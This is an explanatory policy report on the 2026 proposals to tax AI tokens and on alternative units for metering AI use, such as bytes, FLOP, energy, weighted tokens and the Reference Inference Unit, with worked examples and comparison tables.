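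## Proposals to tax tokens, 2026

Tax authorities could also use the records that providers keep for billing. In 2026, several American politicians and business leaders proposed taxing tokens, mainly because governments depend on taxing wages and would lose revenue if AI replaced workers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites an official estimate that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes.

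Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that taxing tokens is practical because AI companies already track usage in tokens to charge their largest customers. He adds that a tax on usage would bring in money even before those companies make a profit. Ramzanali (2026) says in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

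In a video excerpted in PolitiQuote's *My plan is a first step, a tax on AI*, Casar also called tokens "basically just a measurement of how much compute they use". That is roughly true within one model, but not across models of different sizes.

Some proposals would charge a fixed amount per token. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, for commercial providers only. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes a plan by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, for a tax of a fraction of a cent per token. Cuban's maximum of 0.00005 cents per token would fit that description, but so would a thousandth of a cent, which is $10 per million tokens and enough to double the input price of GPT-6 Astra.

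Other proposals would take a percentage of what customers pay. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% tax on token charges. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taking 3% of the revenue from model use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### A fixed levy compared with a percentage

Suppose two providers charge the same amount for the same text but split it into different numbers of tokens. Provider A uses a million tokens for an English text and charges $7 per million. Provider B uses 1.4 million, matching the ratio Playcode found between Claude and GPT, and charges $5 per million. The table also covers the same content in a language with a token premium of 5, about the premium for Odia with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

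| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | | |
| Tokens | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
| Bill before tax | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Levy of 50 cents per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Tax of 10% of the bill | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| **Language with a premium of 5** | | |
| Tokens | 5.0 million | 7.0 million |
| Bill before tax | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| Levy of 50 cents per million tokens | $2.50 | $3.50 |
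| Tax of 10% of the bill | $3.50 | $3.50 |

For the same text at the same price, B's customers pay 40% more tax than A's under the fixed levy and the same amount under the percentage tax. Under either tax, speakers of the second language pay five times as much tax as English speakers, because the bill already reflects the token premium.

Provider B could cut its levy by 29% by training its next model with A's tokenizer and raising its price to $7 per million tokens, which would keep the bill before tax the same. If the levy applied to billed units, B could instead keep its tokenizer and bill in units of four tokens, each at four times the old price, reducing the levy by 75%. A law with a fixed levy would therefore have to define a token precisely. Even if the levy applied to native tokens, it would be four to five times as high for a model that reads single bytes as for an ordinary model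 processing the same English text.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg that it is hard to work out what one token is, and that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". This objection is strong against a fixed levy but much weaker against a percentage tax, because an invoice shows an amount of money however the provider counts tokens.

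A fixed levy also adds proportionally more to the price of cheaper tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds 1.25% to the cost of output, 6.25% to ordinary input and 250% to cached input. If it covered cached tokens, the levy would raise the bill for the earlier 20-step agent task by 21% with GPT-6 Astra and by 33% with Fable 5.2.

Falling prices make a fixed levy heavier over time. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens is a 5% tax when the price is $10 per million, but a 20% tax after the price has halved twice. David Friedman raised this problem in a reply to Cuban that The AI Daily Brief summarises. Friedman puts the fall in prices at about 200-fold a year, far more than the halving that Bain's analysts found for 2025. Friedman also objects, correctly, that a flat levy discriminates between languages, but the reply's claim that Mandarin needs two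 to three times as many tokens as English is too high for current tokenizers. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses only 13 to 26% more for Mandarin.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's own bill, H.R. 10044, uses percentages. Casar introduced it with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026. The official record, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), gives its purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and setting up a Work Protection Administration, which would pay for new jobs. The House referred the bill to two committees. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

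The tax would apply to certain companies that develop large foundation models, modify them or sell access to them, with exceptions for some research and non-profit uses. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. A byte, a word or a whole sentence could fit that description. The vagueness matters less than it would for a fixed levy, because a company would owe the larger of two amounts based on money:

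- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of what it received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and would rise if it goes higher. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work. The tax on covered transactions would begin one year after the bill became law.

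In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from gaming the system by changing the definition of a token. But the first amount is already protected against this, because it is based on the tokens' market value, which is their number multiplied by their price. If a company makes its tokens twice as long and doubles the price of each, the value stays the same.

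The choice between the two amounts matters more for tokens that bring in little or no revenue. Since the rates are 2% and 3%, the token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's revenue. The table shows this for a company with $10 billion in revenue from AI services and no related-company transactions:

| Tokens the company uses itself | Value of all its tokens | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
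|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Worth $4 billion | $14 billion | $280 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Worth $8 billion | $18 billion | $360 million | $300 million | $360 million |

A company that sells all its tokens at market price would pay the revenue tax. The token amount could apply to a company that uses its models heavily in its own work, gives them away or sells subscriptions that allow far more usage than the same money would buy at list prices. This assumes that the tax covers all tokens a company processes, as PRIA describes it. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers instead to the value of the tokens companies "sell". If the bill covered only those tokens, the token amount would rarely exceed the revenue tax.

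#### Tokens without a market price

Tokens that a company uses internally have no sale price, so someone has to estimate their value. If the company also sells the same model, officials could multiply the number of internal tokens by the model's list price per token. The tokenizer would then not affect the estimate, because the count and the price use the same unit.

An unreleased model has no list price. If officials used the price of another developer's model instead, the valuation would again depend on how each model's tokenizer splits text. For example, valuing Claude's tokens at GPT's price would overstate the amount of English prose by 40%.

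The treatment of cached tokens could matter even more. The 20-step agent task costs more than five times as much with Fable 5.2 without caching as with it, so the taxable value of the same internal work could vary by as much. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments.

Companies can download and run open-weight models themselves. The bill taxes a company that does so only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would have to establish why those costs fell as well as what the company's tokens were worth.

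### A surcharge at the point of sale

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), first published in March as *Token Taxes*, proposes a percentage surcharge on the customer's bill for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a provider would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens sold. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also receive revenue. Providers below a revenue threshold would be exempt.

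The surcharge would cover only final consumption, so a business that buys AI services for its own work would not pay it. In TaxProf Blog's example of this distinction, the government would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. Some economists support the distinction, arguing that taxing what businesses use makes production less efficient and that taxing the resulting profits does less harm.

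But the exemption weakens the tax as a response to automation. Irwin and colleagues want to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with AI, yet a company that replaced its support staff with a chatbot would pay no surcharge, because it would be buying tokens for business use. In the May article, by contrast, Casar wanted a higher rate for large corporations and saw slower AI adoption as partly a benefit.

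#### Their answer to different tokenizers

Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and propose separate tax rates for model families, based on tokenizer and language. They are less worried about differences between tokenizers because they expect the tax to encourage providers to tokenize text more efficiently and so use less energy.

That answer suits a fixed levy better than their own surcharge. Under a percentage tax, a provider doesn't reduce its tax by packing the same text into fewer, higher-priced tokens, so different tokenizers don't need separate rates. Separate rates for languages could still be useful. In the example above, lowering the rate from 10% to 2% for the language with a premium of 5 would reduce the tax on its text from $3.50 to $0.70, the same as for English.

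#### Three kinds of audit

Irwin and colleagues worry that companies would report fewer tokens to the tax authority than they actually processed. They propose three checks, each used if the one before it fails:

1. **Black-box audit:** The cloud company that runs the model records token use, and the tax authority compares these records with the AI company's report.
2. **Norm tax:** If the authority can't verify the count, it charges for the average number of tokens that such a model uses per request. The averages would differ between languages.
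3. **White-box audit:** The AI company gives an outside auditor information about how the model generated its output.

The paper concedes that the first two checks are still unsolved, so a tax introduced now would need the third and most intrusive one. The first check is also much less useful when one company owns both the cloud service and the model, as Google does, because the company's records would not be independent. The paper would still apply the same rules to such a company. A norm tax would be inaccurate for individual requests, because the amount of reasoning varies so much between them.

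With a percentage surcharge, tax officials could rely mostly on invoices and company accounts, as they do for other sales taxes. They would need token audits mainly for a fixed levy or for tokens that nobody pays for. Companies that run open models on their own hardware are harder to monitor because they have no token invoices and may not use a cloud provider. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor hardware directly.

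### Taxes on revenue, computing and energy

In October 2026, Ramzanali, who works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and supports Casar's bill, listed 34 ways to tax AI without recommending any one of them. A tax on AI revenue or tokens would fall on AI companies and business users. Taxes on cloud computing or data-centre electricity would fall on cloud providers and on data-centre operators, owners and investors. Chip taxes would fall on importers, exporters and data-centre operators.

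A tax on computing would avoid the problem of defining a token. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that such a tax may be easier to audit, but they consider computing a less stable measure of the work that AI replaces. If a provider finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many FLOP, the computing tax falls by half, while a fixed levy per token stays the same. But the percentage surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose would also fall by half if the provider passed on the saving by halving its price.

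Economists disagree about whether slowing automation is desirable. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called a compute tax a sensible way to slow it. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that the tax would slow automation but considers it bad policy.

Some members of Congress want to tax electricity, which, unlike tokens, has a standard unit. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic representative from Oregon, introduced a bill to charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Such a tax would not require counting tokens, but it would also cover data-centre work unrelated to AI and would miss AI services that run abroad. A tax proposed by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, on the gross receipts of US data-centre operators would also miss AI services that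 run abroad.

Other critics oppose any special tax on AI. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution argued in August that it would slow adoption and probably achieve far less than its supporters hope. They would instead reform how capital in general is taxed. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation expects companies to pass an AI tax on to consumers and would rather extend value-added taxes to more digital services.

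Current revenues support the doubts that a tax would raise much money. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion in mid-2026. Even if all of it were taxable, a 3% tax would yield about $3.2 billion a year, less than 0.2% of US payroll taxes. Casar's bill would raise more if AI use and unemployment grew, which is when its sponsors expect the government to need the money.

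### No known threshold in tokens processed

No known law or proposal requires a company to report or to obtain a licence once its models process a certain number of tokens. The EU's token bands describe training data, and the thresholds in California and New York are based on training compute. A proposed US transparency law, described in PRIA's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would measure use by monthly users and downloads.

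A threshold set in processed tokens would need precise counting rules. For the 20-step agent task, the broadest count is almost 150 times the narrowest, so the choice of rule could determine whether a company exceeds the threshold.

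## Units proposed in place of the token

Laws, price lists and statistics could count something other than tokens. Researchers, cloud companies and financial analysts have proposed several other units, and some are already in use. A good unit would pass five tests:

1. The same text always gives the same number.
2. The same content gives the same number in any language.
3. The number tracks the computing resources a request uses.
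4. An outsider can check it.
5. A seller gains nothing by manipulating it.

No unit can pass all five tests. A large model uses more computation to process a page than a small one, so a unit that gives the page the same number for every model can't also track resources. Native tokens fail both consistency tests and track resources only within one model.

### Bytes and characters

A text has the same number of bytes whichever model processes it, and anyone with the text can count them. Roberts and colleagues prefer characters because the number of bytes depends on how a computer encodes the text. Specifying UTF-8 answers that objection, but both counts also need a rule for how letters such as "é" are stored. Software can store "é" as one character, which takes two bytes, or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which takes three.

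Google has used the character as a commercial unit. Early documentation from OpenRouter notes that Google's PaLM models counted text by the character, while GPT, Claude and Llama used longer pieces. Google Cloud's *プロビジョニングされたスループットを測定する* gave the capacity of Gemini 1.5 Flash in characters per second, but Google now gives the capacity of newer Gemini models in tokens.

Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that charging by the character removes a seller's gain from reporting that the same answer was split into more tokens, though the seller could still profit from longer answers. Bytes work less well for comparing languages, since Burmese needs about five times as many bytes as English for the same content. They also work less well for measuring computing resources, since models' token counts for the same Tamil text can differ more than fivefold.

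### One reference tokenizer for every model

Counting every text with the same reference tokenizer gives each text one count and keeps the numbers about the size readers are used to. Two widely used sources of AI statistics tried this and later moved away from it.

OpenRouter's API used to return a normalised token count by default, but according to OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, it now returns counts from each model's own tokenizer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) adds up the input and output tokens on OpenRouter by developer without naming a common tokenizer. It says its weekly totals ensure "comparability across model families", but tokens counted over the same weeks can still differ in size. Among open models, DeepSeek's 14.37 trillion tokens are safely ahead of Qwen's 5.59 trillion. MiniMax (1.26 trillion), Z-AI (1.18 trillion) and TNGTech (1.13 trillion) are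 close enough that a common tokenizer could change their order.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and services, made a similar change on 3 November 2026. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* records that it stopped counting output with OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer and began using the counts that providers report. This makes speeds harder to compare. If GPT and Claude each wrote 466 characters of English a second, their speeds would be 100 and 140 tokens a second, respectively, at Playcode's rates.

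The change does have advantages. A reference tokenizer can count only text that is available, and providers often hide a model's reasoning, but the token counts they report can include it. Token size also cancels out of time per task, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calculates by dividing a model's native tokens per task by its native tokens per second.

A reference tokenizer also applies its own disparities between languages to every model. If GPT-4o's tokenizer were the reference, Odia text would count as five times as long as the same content in English, even for a Sarvam model that encodes Odia efficiently.

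### FLOP and energy

FLOP works well for measuring training but less well for measuring use. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the hardware can do the arithmetic. When it writes, the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Two answers that need the same number of FLOP can therefore occupy the hardware for very different lengths of time. Outsiders also can't calculate the FLOP of a closed model without knowing how many parameters it uses.

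A unit based on energy would count both arithmetic and memory use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the token the role that the kilowatt-hour played in David MacKay's accounts of energy use. But the energy used per token varies with the model, the hardware and how an operator runs them. Aun and colleagues cite published resource estimates for the same model and query that differ 8.2-fold between two hosts. They also mention a commercial unit that assigns kilowatt-hours to output tokens, but its developer keeps the calculation engine proprietary, so customers can't easily check the result.

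Converting energy into tokens can still give a rough sense of scale. Chicago Booth reports a projection that AI will use about 7% of US grid electricity in 2028. The researchers estimate that, at today's efficiency, that electricity could supply 225,000 tokens, or about 169,000 words, per person per day worldwide. The word count assumes 0.75 words per token, a rule of thumb for English. For a language with a token premium of 5, the same tokens would hold the content of about 34,000 English words.

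Billing by FLOP or energy would also reward waste, because a seller with inefficient software or old hardware could charge more for the same answer.

### Weighted tokens from cloud sellers

Customers with steady demand can reserve capacity instead of paying for each token. Microsoft describes ordinary usage as a stock and reserved usage as a flow. Cloud companies weight different kinds of tokens differently to work out how much capacity a customer needs.

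Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* calls these weights burndown rates and says they produce "a standard unit across models". For Gemini 3.8 Flash, an output token counts as five input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. A request with 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens therefore comes to

1,500 + 5 × 300 = 3,000 weighted tokens

Ten such requests a second need 30,000 weighted tokens a second. Google sells capacity in scale units, and each unit covers 675 weighted tokens a second for this model, so the customer needs 45 units. For the older Gemini 3 Flash, Google Cloud's *Supported models* lists 2,015 weighted tokens a second per unit. A weighted token therefore uses about three times as much of a scale unit on the newer model.

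Microsoft's Azure service uses a similar calculation, which Microsoft calls normalized tokens per minute:

normalized tokens = uncached input + output weight × output

Microsoft works through an example with 1,000 requests a minute, each with 200 input tokens and 20 output tokens. The table extends it from GPT-5.2 to two other models, before Microsoft's rounding and minimum purchases:

| Model | Output weight | Normalized tokens per minute | Tokens per minute per capacity unit | Units needed |
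|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 360,000 | 23,750 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 360,000 | 3,400 | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 320,000 | 1,200 | 267 |

Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 reduces the normalized token count by 11% but requires 2.5 times as much capacity. Normalized tokens are only comparable across requests to the same model, so a customer comparing models has to use the capacity units.

These weights also reflect pricing decisions. For most recent models, Microsoft sets the output weight to the ratio of output price to input price. Microsoft doesn't count cached tokens, while Google counts them at a tenth. Aun and colleagues measured a cached token's cost at 58% of an ordinary input token's on a small Llama model writing 420-token answers. The hardware skips the initial processing of cached text but still reads the stored result for every token it writes. A very low price for cached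 tokens therefore shifts some of their cost to output.

### The Reference Inference Unit

In November 2026, Aun and colleagues proposed the Reference Inference Unit (RIU), which measures the hardware resources that a request uses. The RIU has a published derivation and a stated margin of error, unlike the cloud companies' weights. It is based on native tokens, so it doesn't correct for differences between languages.

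#### Why the cost of an output token varies

Providers usually have a model work on several customers' requests at once. At each step, the hardware reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group. It also reads the stored conversation of each request. The cost of one output token, measured in bytes read from memory, is therefore

cost per output token = W / n + K

W is the size of the parameters, n is the number of requests in the group, and K is the size of one stored conversation.

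Aun and colleagues calculated this cost for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, running on one workstation graphics card (GPU) with 2,048 tokens in each conversation. It fell by a factor of 22.5 as the group grew from one request to 70, when the card's memory was full. This implies that W is about 32 times K, which gives the following costs in multiples of K:

| Requests in the group | Share of the parameters | Own conversation | Cost per output token |
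|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7 | 1 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |

The tokenizer and the text are the same in every row. In 648 other combinations of settings, the factor was between 10 and 48. It was smaller for long conversations, because fewer of them fit in memory together.

#### Why no meter can be exact

An ideal meter would have three properties:

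- **Additive:** The total for several requests is the sum of their separate readings.
- **Independent:** A request's reading doesn't depend on other customers' traffic.
- **True to cost:** Total readings are exactly proportional to the resources used, at a rate fixed in advance.

Aun and colleagues prove that no meter has all three. Take n identical requests that each produce T tokens, with n greater than 1.

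1. If the operator serves them together, they cost T × (W + nK).
2. If it serves them one at a time, they cost nT × (W + K), which is more.
3. An independent meter gives each request the same reading in both cases.
4. If the meter is also additive, the two totals are equal.
5. Equal totals can't be proportional to unequal costs, so the meter isn't true to cost.

With the figures above, ten requests served one at a time cost almost eight times as much as ten served together.

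The proof assumes that the number of requests served together can vary. An operator that always served exactly 32 at once would avoid the problem, but requests don't arrive that evenly. Any practical way of charging therefore gives up at least one property. Google and Microsoft fix their weights in advance and bear the extra cost when few requests share the hardware. An operator could instead divide its actual costs afterwards, but then a customer's bill would depend on other customers. Renting out hardware by the hour avoids both problems but doesn't measure individual requests.

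#### How the unit is computed

One RIU is the work needed to generate one token with the same Llama model, at a context of 2,048 tokens and with 32 requests sharing one GPU. On the test hardware, this took 0.242 joules of GPU energy, so a kilowatt-hour would be enough for about 15 million RIUs.

To meter a request, the operator follows these steps:

1. Record the numbers of input and output tokens, the length of the context and any images.
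2. Estimate the arithmetic needed to read the input and the bytes of memory traffic needed to write the output.
3. Convert both into hardware time, assuming that 32 requests share each writing step.
4. Divide by the time needed for the reference token.

For a request with only text, the result has the form

RIUs = c + a × I + b × I² + g × O + m × (C × O + O² / 2)

I is the number of uncached input tokens, O the number of output tokens, and C the length of the context when the model starts to write. The other letters are constants published for each model and version. The I² term comes from attention. The C × O term is there because the model must read the stored context again for every output token. In an example with 1,800 input and 420 output tokens, the C × O term makes up 42% of the cost, although ordinary price lists have no separate charge for it.

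The RIU is always calculated for a group of 32, so a request measures the same number of RIUs however busy the operator is. The operator applies a separate adjustment, based on the recorded group size, to recover its actual costs. Customers with reserved capacity instead pay for the reading of parameters as part of their reservation.

#### From 7.36 to 1.06

Aun and colleagues tested the unit in a simulation with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and five types of customer. They divided each customer's share of the total bill by its share of GPU time. The mispricing figure is the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest, so it would be 1 for a perfectly fair bill.

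| What the operator charges for | Mispricing |
|---|---|
| Input and output tokens at one flat rate | 7.36 |
| Tokens at each model's list prices | 5.05 |
| RIUs | 2.39 |
| RIUs, adjusted for the recorded group size | 1.06 |

Most of the error in the RIU row arises because the models served an average of only 5 to 19 requests at once, not 32. The adjustment nearly removes this error, but it makes the final bill depend on other customers' traffic, as the proof requires.

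Fitting a price table to the operator's own past traffic is simpler and did almost as well under steady conditions, with mispricing between 1.07 and 1.19 in new runs. When the load changed, mispricing rose to between 1.48 and 1.66 with the price table but stayed between 1.07 and 1.08 with the adjusted RIUs. The extra record-keeping is therefore most useful to operators whose traffic varies a lot.

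#### What the test leaves open

The hardware measurements come from three workstation GPUs running one version of one serving program. In short runs with real traffic patterns, the adjusted rating predicted the Llama model's energy use to within 9%, compared with errors of up to 70.5% without the adjustment. For a mixture-of-experts model, the error reached 26%, because the model reads more parameter data as the group grows. Leading commercial models are much larger and run across many chips, which adds communication overhead that these tests don't cover.

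The mispricing figures are weaker evidence than the hardware measurements because the simulation and the meter use the same cost model for serving requests, which partly explains their close agreement.

A closed developer would also have to publish its constants or let an auditor certify them, because outsiders can work out only some of the ratios between them from response times. The adjustment also gives operators a new number to misreport, the group size. An operator that records a group of 16 instead of 32 doubles the charge for reading the parameters. The operator owns both meters in the proposal, so customers would depend on an auditor to detect this.

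### Cost per completed task

The FinOps Foundation recommends using the cost per successful outcome. Customers can also use the cost per task that Artificial Analysis publishes for its own collection of tests. The company multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price, so a tokenizer that produces more tokens raises the cost per task only if the total charge is higher.

However, Artificial Analysis divides by the number of tasks, not the number of correct answers. A model that quickly gives wrong answers could look cheap, so readers have to consider its cost alongside its score. The cost per task also depends on which tasks are included. A company that wants help with Tamil correspondence learns little from the cost of solving English science questions.

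Outsiders can check a cost per task by repeating the tests, though the length of a model's reasoning varies between runs. Sellers could influence the result by treating the tester's requests differently. Artificial Analysis's terms for providers therefore forbid special hardware, different model versions and unusually small batches of requests. Artificial Analysis also compares its results with those from independent accounts. These measures make manipulation harder, but they don't prevent developers from training models to do well on familiar tests.

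### Token allowances and futures

Some companies already sell tokens like other utilities and commodities. Aun and colleagues report that China's three mobile operators offer monthly token allowances similar to mobile data bundles. China Telecom combines them with connectivity and security. In Singapore, Singtel launched a token-metered service for companies in October 2026.

A token allowance covers different amounts of text with different models, whereas a gigabyte of mobile data is the same amount whichever website a customer visits. At Playcode's characters-per-token rates, 10 million tokens would be 46.6 million characters of English prose with GPT and 33.3 million with Claude. An operator could avoid this by offering only models that share a tokenizer, or by listing how much text the allowance covers with each model.

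Semafor suggested in May 2026 that AI tokens may be "the first true digital store of value". But nobody can store the computation that produces a token. People can only hold or trade a claim on future service, and the claim's value depends on the model and the company behind it.

Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes a contract for customers who want protection from price changes. A futures contract fixes a price in advance, and this one would cover a million "standard inference tokens". A token would qualify if it came from a model that matched GPT-4 Turbo's results of January 2024, including at least 86% on the MMLU test. The contract would pay out in cash according to an index of providers' prices. The index would weight providers by their sales volume, with a limit of 30% for any one provider, and adjust their prices for capability:

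adjusted price = listed price × standard model's score / provider's model's score

Xing argues that the token is already highly standardized because the whole industry quotes prices per million tokens, but a shared way of quoting prices does not make the quantity the same. Xing also compares the performance requirement to quality standards for crude oil. Oil contracts, however, also measure quantity in barrels, which have a fixed size, while the proposed token does not.

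This would leave customers exposed to tokenizer changes. Suppose a company expects to buy 100 billion tokens at $5 per million and hedges the $500,000 bill with futures. Its provider then introduces a tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens from the same text, and keeps the price per token the same. The bill rises to $650,000, but the futures pay nothing because the price index hasn't moved.

The capability adjustment is also weak. If the index used MMLU scores, even a perfect score would lower a model's adjusted price by only 14%, while Xing notes that prices for tokens of similar capability can differ more than tenfold. In Xing's simulations, futures reduced the variation in customers' costs by 62 to 78%, but the simulations vary the price of a standard token, not the number of tokens a customer needs for the same work.

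### Where the comparison with electricity fails

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", Michigan Public reports. The comparison with electricity is partly right. Neither electricity nor a model's computation is easy to store, so suppliers need enough capacity for peak demand. Customers of either can pay for what they use, for reserved capacity or for both.

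It fails in four other respects:

- **Quantity:** A kilowatt-hour has a fixed size and a token doesn't.
- **Rate and total:** One kilowatt for an hour is always one kilowatt-hour. A rate of 100 tokens a second for an hour gives 360,000 tokens, but the work behind them depends on the model and on how many requests share the hardware.
- **Usefulness:** An appliance runs equally well on electricity from any supplier. A better model may finish a task with far fewer tokens.
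- **Metering:** International standards set limits on the errors of electricity meters. AI companies count tokens with their own software, and no comparable standard covers them.

The kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect the cost of supply either, since electricity costs more to supply when demand is high. Utilities handle this with time-dependent prices and separate charges for capacity. The unit works because it measures a fixed quantity, and utilities recover their costs through the price. The byte is the nearest equivalent for text.

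### Matching the unit to the purpose

| Unit | Same number for the same text? | Same number in any language? | Tracks resources? | Can outsiders check it? | Resists manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native tokens | No | No | Roughly, within one model | Visible text, if they can use the tokenizer | No |
| Bytes or characters | Yes | No | No | Yes, for visible text | Yes, except for padded answers |
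| Tokens of a reference tokenizer | Yes | No | No | Yes, for visible text | Yes, except for padded answers |
| FLOP | No | No | Well for training, poorly for output | Only with details of the model | No |
| Energy | No | No | Yes | Rarely for a single request | No |
| Cloud sellers' weighted tokens | No | No | Partly | The arithmetic, but not the basis for the weights | No |
| RIUs | No | No | Closely, if adjusted for group size | With an auditor | Only with audits |
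| Cost per completed task | Not applicable | Only if tested in each language | No, it measures spending | By repeating the tasks | Partly |

The same units suit different purposes:

| Unit | Research | Billing | Law | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native tokens | Estimating training compute | Itemising use of one model | Only with the tokenizer named | Growth at one company |
| Bytes or characters | Comparing losses and datasets | Visible text | Size of training data | Amount of text |
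| Tokens of a reference tokenizer | Comparing context windows | Comparing quotes | Only with a fixed version | Totals across models |
| FLOP | Planning training | Poor | Training thresholds | Computation performed |
| Energy | Measuring efficiency | Poor | Electricity taxes | Demand on the grid |
| Cloud sellers' weighted tokens | Poor | Reserved capacity | Poor | Poor |
| RIUs | Studying serving costs | Settlement between operators | Untested | Untested |
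| Cost per completed task | Comparing models | Choosing a provider | Hard to define success | Needs standard tasks |

Replacing native token counts everywhere would discard useful information. These counts determine whether a document fits in a context window, how many steps a model takes and, under current price lists, how much a customer pays. A developer could keep them and also publish the average bytes per token, which would let anyone convert a count into an amount of text.

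For example, the input prices of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra convert to $2.40 and $2.15 per million bytes of English prose. Buyers can use these figures to compare what the same text costs on each model, without either company changing how it bills.

Publishing these figures would take very little work, because a developer only has to run its tokenizer on a set of sample texts. It wouldn't have to release the tokenizer. Every developer should use the same samples, since a company could otherwise choose text that suits its tokenizer's vocabulary. The samples should cover several languages and kinds of text, including code.

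A sample average is less suitable for converting the size of a training set or a national usage total, because the mix of text may be unusual. The organisation reporting the tokens could also report the total bytes of the same text. For usage statistics, it would still need to list cached, reasoning, image and audio tokens separately, because bytes per token can't correct for differences in which kinds of tokens a total includes.
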